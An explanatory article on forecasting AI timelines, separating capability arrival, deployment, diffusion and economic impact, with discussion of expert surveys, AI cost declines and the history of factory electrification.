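# AI milestones and timelines: capability, deployment and economic impact

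## The stages between a first capable AI system and a changed economy

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Forecasters most often try to date artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, although definitions differ. Published dates range from a year or two to many decades away. This is partly because forecasters disagree about how fast the technology is improving, and partly because they are dating different events, which can be decades apart: the day a system first works in a laboratory, the year when most firms use it, or the year when its effects appear in national statistics.

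Two forecasts from 2026 appear to conflict. In February, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* (2026) that he saw roughly even odds of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years, or perhaps three. By this he meant AI that matches Nobel Prize winners intellectually and can do the digital work that people do. He gave much the same date in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). In September, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), called growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and considered 4 to 5 per cent a more reasonable baseline.

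It would be easy to conclude that Amodei expects a transformed economy by 2028 and that the economists think he is wrong about AI. But Moll and Imas are no sceptics about the technology: they think an explosion in capabilities is already under way. And Amodei was much less sure about the money than about the machines. Once the geniuses exist, he told Patel, the trillions of dollars in revenue might follow after one year or two, and he could stretch it to five, though he doubted it would take that long. His date is for a capability and theirs is for a change in output, so both could be right. (They do disagree about growth itself, since Amodei has also talked of 10 to 15 per cent a year.)

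The gap between the two dates affects how Anthropic spends. Fortune (2026) reported the interview as an explanation of why the company is more cautious than its rivals. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order them before it knows what its revenue will be. Amodei gave the example of a company that commits to spending $1 trillion a year on computing and then earns $800 billion. It would go bankrupt even if it had forecast the technology perfectly.

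### Seven stages and how to recognise them

Between a first capable system and a changed economy there are several steps, which come in roughly this order:

| Stage | What it means | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrival | Some AI system can do the task, at any cost and in any place, including inside a laboratory | One documented success at the whole task |
| Internal deployment | The developer uses the system in its own work | The developer's spending on the system and the share of staff work it handles |
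| Release | People outside the developer can use the system | A public launch |
| Affordable cost | The system does the work for less than people charge | The full price of a finished task, set against the wages it would replace |
| Deployment | At least one organisation uses the system in real work | Records of routine use, as opposed to trials |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through firms, sectors and countries | Repeated surveys or usage logs with a rising share |
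| Economic impact | Deployment changes output, productivity, wages or employment | A shift in those statistics that economists can trace to AI |

The arrival of the capability may be the hardest stage to assign a date, though it sounds the easiest. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AGI is not a milestone*, contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which unmistakably worked and changed geopolitics at once. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, because no particular level of ability has special significance and nothing in the economy changes until people put the system to use. Amodei disagrees that the arrival would be hard to recognize. He told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly sides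 with Amodei but allows that a laboratory could build such a system, keep quiet about it and never release it directly. The first public demonstration therefore gives outsiders only the latest date at which the capability can have arrived.

Internal deployment is nearly as hard to observe, yet some of the best-known timelines are about it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid 2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*), and the August update shortened the group's timelines slightly more. The date refers to a preference inside one company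 about one kind of work, though a newspaper reader who sees "2028" may picture mass unemployment in that year.

Outsiders get a little evidence on this stage and some on the later ones. In October, Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding was rising sharply and that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled. The spending is a sign of internal deployment and the daily use is a sign of diffusion, but neither is evidence of economic impact.

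The stages overlap. Prices keep falling long after the first customers sign up, and a developer may release a system on the same day its own staff start using it. Each task also goes through the stages separately and may be in several at once. Programming is the clearest example. Amodei described to Patel a series of steps that starts with AI writing 90 per cent of the lines of code, then all of them. AI next does 90 per cent of the whole job, including setting up environments, testing features and writing memos, and then all of the job as it exists today. The last step is a 90 per cent fall in demand for engineers. In 2025 he predicted the first step, which he says came true at Anthropic and many of its customers, but people thought he was predicting the fall in demand for engineers.

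For the same reason, a deployment lag (the time from capability arrival to deployment) has no definite length until someone specifies how much use counts as deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give an example from medicine. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but that included software for transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 per cent in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 per cent the year before. AI had therefore reached most doctors if any use counts, but not if only help with diagnosis counts.

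### In the lab or in the field

In *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2023) responds to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, a paper whose very low estimate depends heavily on what it counts as AGI. As Newman reads it, the paper requires human-level AI with robot bodies, in mass quantities and at under $25 an hour. Someone who requires only a single disembodied intelligence that fills a data centre could accept much of the paper's reasoning and still expect AGI soon.

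Newman listed ten conditions and asked which of them any given forecast assumes. Five describe the machine itself. Quality is whether it performs like a mediocre worker or a world-class one; chess programs took about 30 years to get from passable amateur play in the late 1960s to beating the world champion in 1997. Independence is whether it can work unsupervised. Newman's example is self-driving cars, which took many years to go from doing 99 per cent of the job to doing all of it. Speed is how long it takes to do a task compared with a person. Training status is whether it arrives ready for a particular job or, like a new graduate, still has to learn it. Physicality is whether it has a robot body, and whether that body can do surgery or only simple tasks in a controlled setting.

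These five matter even for dating the arrival of a capability, because they determine what "can do the task" means. Two people who agree about every fact might still date the arrival of an AI lawyer years apart if only one of them allows a human supervisor.

An AI system's economic effect depends partly on its cost and availability. Most workers earn between a few dollars and a few hundred dollars an hour, so Newman calls a human-level AGI at $1,000 an hour a laboratory curiosity and one at $1 an hour profoundly transformative. Even at $1 an hour, running a million copies would require enough chips, and chip factories take years to expand. Two further conditions, real-world applicability and reliability, determine whether a system that passes tests is usable in a workplace. Newman illustrates applicability with radiology, where the job market had hardly changed 11 years after a breakthrough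 in image recognition, partly because every hospital keeps its data differently. His definition of reliability includes safety and security, so the system must handle unusual circumstances and withstand attacks. The last condition is adoption, which can be slow. Newman noted in 2023 that many industries still used fax machines.

How many of the ten conditions have to hold depends on what the forecast is for. Newman thought a few expert-level systems in one laboratory might be enough to design a bioweapon. It might take thousands or millions of systems for AI to speed up its own development, and many millions, probably with physical bodies, to massively change the whole economy. He concluded that a useful forecast should map the whole rollout instead of naming one date.

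His list has a gap because nearly everything on it describes AI workers individually. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation requires AI agents to reach thresholds in how well they coordinate with each other, as well as in individual skill. If they are right, even a cheap, reliable and widely available AI worker could change the economy little until such agents can work together.

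### Invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor instead divide the same period into four stages, adapted from the older theory of how innovations spread. Invention produces a new method or capability, such as a large language model. Innovation turns it into a useful product. Adoption is individual people learning to use the product and changing their habits. Diffusion is the wider social process in which organisations, laws and norms also change, which often requires many parties to act together. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, gives a legal example in which a new language model is an invention, a better legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms taking up the tool in large numbers is diffusion. In a World Bank talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan used a programming example, in which the product is an AI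 code editor and early adoption is individuals making simple apps with it.

Invention corresponds to capability arrival. Innovation is harder to place among the seven stages, because a company may release a model long before anyone has built the product that makes it useful. For example, almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Use rose dramatically after OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a switch that chose the right model automatically.

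The two summarize this as "deployment is not diffusion". Their use of "deployment" can confuse, because they mean putting a capability into a product that people can access, which is closer to release in the table above. They argue that this step has become almost instantaneous for AI, while the later ones have not. They expect the later steps to take decades even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so a disappointing new model should not count as evidence for their view, nor a breakthrough as evidence against it.

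### How long it takes to get from $1,000 an hour to $1

Affordable cost is the only stage whose waiting time can be calculated with simple arithmetic. If Newman's laboratory curiosity, a human-level system that costs $1,000 an hour to run, becomes transformative at $1 an hour, its cost has to fall a thousandfold. If the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, that takes log 1,000 ÷ log *r* years.

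Newman got his *r* by combining two trends. Computing power per dollar was improving by about 27 per cent a year, or 1.6-fold over two years. The efficiency of AI algorithms was doubling every nine months, which is about a 6.3-fold gain over two years. Multiplied together, these gains cut costs tenfold every two years. A thousandfold fall takes three of these two-year periods, so the wait is six years.

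Newer estimates show prices falling faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Their article summarises Epoch AI's full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026). In the less than 18 months after January 2025, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Across all five benchmarks, the price fell about 13-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, had earlier estimated a 5- to 10-fold fall a year.

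| Estimate | Fall in price per year | Years from $1,000 to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Newman | 3.2-fold | 6.0 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, low end | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, high end | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 2.7 |

The 13-fold figure is an average, and the decline in price slows over time. Roodman and Bye find that the price is falling 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a given score, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate slows steadily between those two values and then holds, the thousandfold fall still takes a little under three years, because the fastest decline comes first.

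The starting price of $1,000 an hour and the finishing price of $1 are guesses too. Newman warned that the first AGI might cost far more than $1,000 an hour, and every extra factor of ten adds two years on his trend or about eleven months on Epoch's. But the system would become cheaper than many workers well before its price fell to $1. Starting from $1,000 and falling at Epoch's rate, it would undercut a specialist paid $200 an hour after about eight months and a clerk paid $20 after about a year and a half, so the date it becomes affordable depends on the occupation.

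The larger uncertainty is whether a trend in benchmark prices applies to jobs at all. Epoch's figure is the price of reaching a fixed score on a test, and Roodman and Bye themselves call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Applying the figure to an hour of a lawyer's or engineer's work is an assumption, and some evidence counts against it. Epoch AI's Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work in November. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

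A reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article raised a related objection. Finished work costs more than running the model, because someone must also pay for retries, checks and a person to approve the output before it is used. Those costs need not fall 13-fold a year. If each hour of machine work needs six minutes of checking by someone who earns $50 an hour, that hour will cost at least $5 and cannot reach Newman's $1, however cheap the model becomes.

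## Which stage milestone definitions and expert surveys ask about

Most AI forecasts give a date for a milestone that has already been defined, and a few words in the definition determine which of the seven stages the date belongs to. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI in 2016. OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter, and Amodei's "country of geniuses" comes from his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The computer scientist Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by the mental abilities of a well-educated person, and the forecasting question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* quotes their definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) contains the definition that the institute gave its own panel. The research group AI Impacts asks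 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in a series of surveys of AI researchers.

| Milestone | Operative words | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Capability arrival or diffusion, depending on the reading |
| Amodei's milestone | "country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Capability arrival |
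| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | "human-level AI, not economy-level AI" | Capability arrival |
| HLMI, AI Impacts | "better and more cheaply than human workers" | Capability arrival and affordable cost |
| AGI, Forecasting Research Institute | "commercially available" | Release, with a limit on cost |
| Transformative AI, Karnofsky | "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" | Economic impact |

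OpenAI's wording fits two stages. A system could "outperform humans" in a trial, which is capability arrival, or by doing most paid work better than the people who used to do it, which is diffusion. Because the work must be "economically valuable", the list of jobs a system has to master also changes as companies deploy AI, since work is no longer worth much once AI does it for almost nothing.

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is closer to a pure capability milestone, since the geniuses only have to exist. But he also specified that the developer could run millions of copies at once, so a single laboratory demonstration would not meet his definition.

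Karnofsky's definition doesn't specify any capability. A fairly narrow system could meet it by changing the economy enough. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published report on the AI Impacts surveys, also notes that AI might transform the economy without being general. A highly capable system that nobody used could not meet the definition, so a forecast of transformative AI includes a guess about adoption, even if the forecaster doesn't mention one.

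### Definitions that combine several stages

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI has three parts, each belonging to a different stage. The system must beat 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It must also be on sale, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If a company built such a system but kept it for its own research, it would not count as AGI. If the company sold it at four times the cost of employing an accountant, it would count, but few employers would have a reason to buy it. The date when AGI arrives under this definition is therefore a poor guide for anyone worried about what happens inside laboratories or about jobs.

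The forecasting question that relies on Hendrycks's definition has a simpler version of the same problem. The definition covers only abilities, but the question's title refers to what will happen before AGI "is released". Someone who expects a laboratory to hold back its first AGI for a year could use either the date the system meets the definition or the date it is released.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*, the paper Newman was answering, combines the most stages but keeps them separate in its calculation. In it, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders list ten things that must all go right by 2043, give each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those probabilities together.

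| Conditions | Probabilities | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI; a way for it to learn faster than people do | 60%, 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale; a massive increase in chips and power | 60%, 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation, AI-caused delay, war, pandemic or depression | 70%, 90%, 70%, 90%, 95% | 0.4% |

The first row, which roughly corresponds to capability arrival, has a probability of 24 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 0.4 per cent is 60 times smaller because it also requires the AI to be cheap and available in large enough quantities to deploy at scale. A critic who thinks 0.4 per cent is far too low might therefore agree with the paper about capability and disagree only about chip production.

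### The AI Impacts surveys

Surveys of AI researchers are the most cited evidence on timelines. In the largest series, AI Impacts asked people who had recently published at leading AI conferences about two milestones that sound almost identical. The first survey, in 2016, drew 352 responses. In 2022, 738 people took part, or 17 per cent of those invited. In 2023, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in six venues instead of two and offered them $50 each. It received 2,778 responses, from 15 per cent of those invited.

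Each respondent gave three estimates, for example the number of years within which they thought the milestone had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of being reached. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three estimates and then averaged the curves. The dates below are the years in which the averaged curve reaches 50 per cent. FAOL stands for full automation of labor.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | FAOL | Gap in years |
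|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

AI Impacts assigned questions at random, so not everyone answered both. The 2023 dates come from 1,714 answers about HLMI and 774 about FAOL.

The survey defines HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". FAOL is the point when every occupation is fully automatable, which means machines "could be built" to do each one better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions instruct respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

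Both questions ask when the capability will exist at an affordable cost, not when it will be deployed, so the 69-year gap cannot simply be read as a deployment lag. If anything, FAOL has the lower bar, since it only requires that the machines *could be built*. Logically, FAOL should also come no later than HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one complicated task, and machines that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and write that they do not know what accounts for it.

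### Why the two dates are 69 years apart

One possibility is that respondents thought about adoption anyway. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest this from their experience testing the questions in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the same study. The published version omits this suggestion. "Full automation of labor" does sound like something that happens to workers, while "high-level machine intelligence" sounds like a property of a machine.

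Some of the survey's other answers count against this. Before the FAOL question, the same respondents estimated when four individual occupations would be fully automatable, under the same instruction. They expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to be fully automatable before 2040, which is too soon to include several decades of adoption. But the phrase "full automation of labor" appeared only after those questions, so it could have changed how people read the FAOL question without affecting their earlier answers.

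The shape of the answers might also help. If people had taken a date for HLMI and added a standard delay for adoption, the gap would be about the same at every level of probability. In the published curves it is nothing like the same. Respondents gave HLMI a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and FAOL a 10 per cent chance by 2037, so the gap is ten years at that level and 69 at even odds. Unfortunately, this depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the 2023 data. Among people who were asked for years, the median answers were:

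| Chance of the milestone | HLMI | FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years | 35 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years | 50 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 100 years | 50 years |

These gaps are much steadier and would fit a standard delay of about 50 years reasonably well. The same survey can therefore look like evidence for or against an adoption delay, depending on whether one averages curves or takes medians.

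Adamczewski found that respondents split over FAOL. For the years 2080 and 2100, one large cluster put the probability of FAOL near zero and another put it near one. He found no such split for HLMI. The late FAOL date therefore comes largely from a group who thought full automation would hardly be possible this century, rather than from everyone adding a few decades. Delays in adoption are unlikely to explain that group's view.

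The order of the questions could have produced that group. Before dating full automation, people in the FAOL branch dated the four occupations and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably led them to give later dates for full automation, and the HLMI question had no such step. AI Impacts could test this by randomising the order, but has published no such test.

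The preprint also suggests that respondents may have assumed that occupations include physical work and tasks do not. If so, the extra decades they forecast for occupations would reflect their expectations about robots. But most of the jobs they named as the last to be automated were not manual. The largest category was computer and mathematical occupations, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77 and healthcare practitioners, which include surgeons, with 56. The respondents, who were AI researchers, apparently expected the last job to be similar to their own. The survey's list of tasks also included physical ones, such as wiring a house and folding laundry, although each respondent saw only four of the 39 tasks.

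A related explanation is that respondents took "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, while an occupation also involves vague responsibilities and judgement about what to do next. Respondents gave even odds that AI could research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper within 19 years, or by 2042. They put the occupation of AI researcher later than all 39 tasks, the last of which they dated to 2050. The occupation therefore comes at least eight years after what many people would consider its main task, even though both items concern the same field and neither mentions adoption.

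Part of that difference could come from the word "feasible", which has two meanings in the survey. A single task counts as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whatever the cost. Automating an occupation counts as feasible only if machines could also do the work more cheaply than people.

Finally, only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have expected a war or some other disaster to set research back. This seems the weakest of the explanations. Those respondents would have had to think, unprompted, of a disaster that would delay automation by decades but not affect truck driving and sales, which had early forecast dates.

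The contrast between tasks and occupations probably matters most, and the question about the last job strengthens it. Some respondents may well have added adoption delays, but the data do not show how many did or how long the delays were. A large effect of wording would not be surprising either. Respondents asked for the year of a 50 per cent chance of HLMI put it 17 years away on average, while those asked for the chance by a given year put it 34 years away. The FAOL date is also unstable. It moved 48 years closer between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, while the HLMI date moved 13 years closer.

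Readers of the research literature mostly see the earlier date, for HLMI. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported a forecast for either milestone. Six gave only HLMI, one gave both, and none gave only FAOL. He recommends pooling the answers into one forecast, which has a median of 2073, so that people cannot pick the number they prefer. That would work, but 2073 is a compromise between two sets of answers that nobody has reconciled, and it would hide the gap between them, which is the most interesting thing in the data. Printing both dates with the wording of each question seems better.

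*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) correctly describes the 69 years as a framing effect, but it uses a different survey's definition of HLMI: being able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That phrase comes from Müller and Bostrom's older survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), whose respondents gave even odds of HLMI by around 2040 to 2050. Their milestone is much easier to reach because it requires AI to match a typical human in most professions, rather than do every task better and more cheaply than people.

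All of these answers are now old. In October 2025, Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ*, a page about the survey's methods, that results from a fourth survey, held in 2024, were coming soon. The AI Impacts blog still listed no results from that survey in May 2026.

### A panel that asks about capability and use separately

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) comes closer to separating the stages. Since June 2025, its 339 computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists have answered regular surveys (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, the same questions. Most questions specify a number, a date and the source that will be used to resolve them.

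| Stage | Question | Experts' forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Capability arrival | Best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 |
| Release, with a limit on cost | Year when most panelists agree that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
| Diffusion | Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 18% in 2030, from about 4% in late 2024 |
| Diffusion | Share of US ride-hailing trips in cars that need no driver | 20% in 2030, from about 0.3% in late 2024 |
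| Economic impact | Chance that AI's effect by 2040 at least rivals that of the Industrial Revolution | 35% |

The row on driverless cars is an example of a measurable deployment lag. Waymo's cars were already carrying paying passengers without a driver in 2024, so the capability existed, at least in a few cities. The median expert did not expect such cars to provide a fifth of trips until 2030.

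LEAP also asks for the percentage change in the number of people employed in groups of occupations. Lawyers, architects and software developers are among the occupations representing white-collar work. Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will resolve the question. Because it measures employment and not AI capability, a forecaster can consistently expect AI to become excellent at legal work and the number of human lawyers to grow.

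The institute explicitly separates capability from adoption when it describes whole scenarios. In one question, it gives panelists three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, and tells them to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption". It adds that regulation, social norms or slow integration could keep AI from doing everything it is capable of. A capability counts only if an AI system has it reliably and for no more than a professional's salary, so the question is again about feasibility rather than a one-off laboratory success.

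The LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario in 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities, since someone who was certain that progress would be moderate might still expect 23 per cent of her colleagues to call it rapid. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) compared the question with the reported result, and the blogger titotal explained the error in detail. The institute then corrected the wording. Critics also objected that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and panelists who expected less had no option to choose.

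In the survey from April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a 25 per cent chance that it happens by 2039. Multiplied together, these give about 20 per cent. Yet experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance that AI will rival or exceed the Industrial Revolution by 2040. The comparison is rough, because one figure comes from medians and the other from averages, but it suggests that many experts think the economic impact could come before AGI as the institute defines it. The two forecasts are consistent, because the definition requires near-mastery of every non-physical occupation and AI could change a great deal without it.

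The panel's capability forecasts have often been too slow. In one survey, the median expert expected the best AI to score 33 per cent on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. By September 2026, models had reached 94 per cent on FrontierMath, exceeding the 75 per cent forecast, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

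The 18 per cent forecast for work hours could still be right, because experts can expect AI capabilities far too late and still correctly predict how much people will use AI. If LEAP had asked for a single date for "advanced AI", readers couldn't tell which part of the answer needed revising.

Another way to separate the stages is to assume that one has happened and ask what would follow. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, did this with the Forecasting Research Institute. They described several hypothetical advances in AI's ability to automate AI research, then asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much progress would accelerate and how society would change. The answers are weak evidence because there were only 18 participants. But since all of them assumed the same advances, their disagreements about the effects cannot come from disagreement about when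 the capability will arrive.

### Rewriting "When will AI replace accountants?"

The question "When will AI replace accountants?" could be about any stage from capability arrival to economic impact. LEAP's rules suggest how to split it into separate questions, each with a threshold, a source of evidence and someone to decide doubtful cases. The details below are one possible choice.

| Stage | Question | How to settle it |
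|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | In what year will an AI system first match qualified accountants on a representative set of their work, for less than they charge? | A panel chooses 200 real, anonymised jobs in advance, such as tax returns, month-end accounts and audit checks. Graders compare the results without knowing who did each job. |
| First paid use | In what year will a business first pay for a full year of bookkeeping and a tax return that no accountant prepared or reviewed? | The contract and the filed return, with confirmation from the customer. Three outside experts decide disputed cases. |
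| Majority use | In what year will more than half of US accounting firms use AI to prepare most of their clients' tax returns? | A representative survey of firms, repeated every year with the same wording. |
| Employment | In what year will the number of accountants and auditors in the US first fall below half its May 2025 level? | The occupational employment figures of the Bureau of Labor Statistics. |

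In a made-up example, a forecaster answers 2028, 2029, 2037 and "probably never" without contradicting themselves. A journalist could report that AI will replace accountants in two years after seeing only the first answer, or that accountants have nothing to fear after seeing only the last.

Several choices in the table affect the dates. In the feasibility question, the cost should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking the output, for the reasons that apply to Newman's $1 an hour. The question should exclude any signature the law requires from a human, as AI Impacts excluded jury service, because otherwise it would partly be about legislation. As with the survey of American doctors, the date of majority use depends on whether any use of AI counts or only its use for most returns.

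The employment question has a clear answer, but that answer does not establish a cause. The number of accountants could fall because of a recession or because firms moved the work abroad. It could also rise while AI did most of the old work, if cheaper accounting led businesses to buy more of it. Conditional forecasts would partly address this problem. Forecasters would estimate the number of accountants in 2040 twice, first assuming that majority use arrives by 2035 and then assuming that it does not. The difference between the two estimates would show how strongly forecasters connect AI with job losses, though something else could still cause both the AI use and the losses.

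The same people should answer all the questions, in random order. Subtracting a person's feasibility date from their date for majority use would then give their forecast of the deployment lag. The AI Impacts results can't be used this way because different people dated HLMI and FAOL. It would also help to test the questions on a few people first by asking them to explain what they think each one means. AI Impacts did this and still got a puzzling 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL. LEAP had to discard a question about AI tutoring in schools because so many panelists misunderstood it.

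## How long earlier technologies took to spread and raise productivity

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies the speed of diffusion as one of the three main disputes among AI forecasters. Forecasts of how long AI will take to get from a first success to everyday use in most firms usually draw on earlier technologies. Narayanan, for instance, compares AI with the electrification of factories, which took decades. Electrification is a useful place to start because historians have good figures for both how fast it spread and when productivity rose.

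### Electric motors in American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard comparison in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. He reviewed the evidence again and answered his critics in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000). Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, and an electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine 1983). Yet in 1899 motors provided only about 5 per cent of the power driving machinery in American factories, and their share reached half only in about 1919.

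| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour of work (1879 = 100) | Output per unit of capital (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 0.5% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | about 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output per unit of labour and capital together, grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. This growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Output per hour rose by 12 per cent in the decade to 1919 and by 72 per cent in the decade after it. Output per unit of capital also rose, after falling for 40 years.

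Factory buildings were a major reason for the delay. A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned metal shafts hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, so managers had to line up the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work. All the shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were running, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

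At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Devine mentions a textile mill in Connecticut where one motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories moved to "group drive", with a motor and a short shaft for each group of machines. Under "unit drive", which spread later, every machine had its own motor and the shafts disappeared.

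Unit drive, in which each machine had its own electric motor, let engineers arrange machines in the order of the work, install overhead cranes where the drive shafts had been, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machines and workers. Energy savings were trivial by comparison, because fuel or electricity for driving machines made up only 0.5 to 3 per cent of production costs.

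Engineers were reporting these gains in 1901, but most manufacturers waited. David and Wright think this was largely because the existing factories still worked and it did not pay to scrap them. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, since each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's peak load. Some engineers still defended group drive in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962. The real price of electricity also fell slowly at first, by 1.3 per cent a year between 1892 and 1902, compared with 10 per cent a year between 1912 and 1920.

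Electrification was probably not the only cause of the jump in productivity growth in the 1920s. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70 per cent higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Expensive labour gave employers another reason to reorganise. David and Wright attribute the jump to electrification and higher wages together.

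The technology reached its first factory about two years after release and supplied half of all factory power about 38 years after release. Its economic impact became obvious only in the decade after that.

### Calculating the speed of adoption

Economists often describe the spread of a technology with an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve. Adoption starts slowly, speeds up, and slows down again as fewer potential users remain:

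d(t) = D / (1 + exp(−κ(t − t₀)))

Here d(t) is the share of potential users who have adopted the technology by year t. D is the ceiling, the share who will eventually adopt it. The midpoint t₀ is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and κ (kappa) sets the speed of adoption. The function exp raises the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets.

Going from 10 to 90 per cent of the ceiling takes 2 ln 9/κ years, or about 4.4/κ. This is the difference between the dates at which d(t) equals 0.1D and 0.9D. At 0.1D, the denominator is 10, so exp(−κ(t − t₀)) is 9 and t is t₀ − ln 9/κ. At 0.9D, the same steps give t₀ + ln 9/κ.

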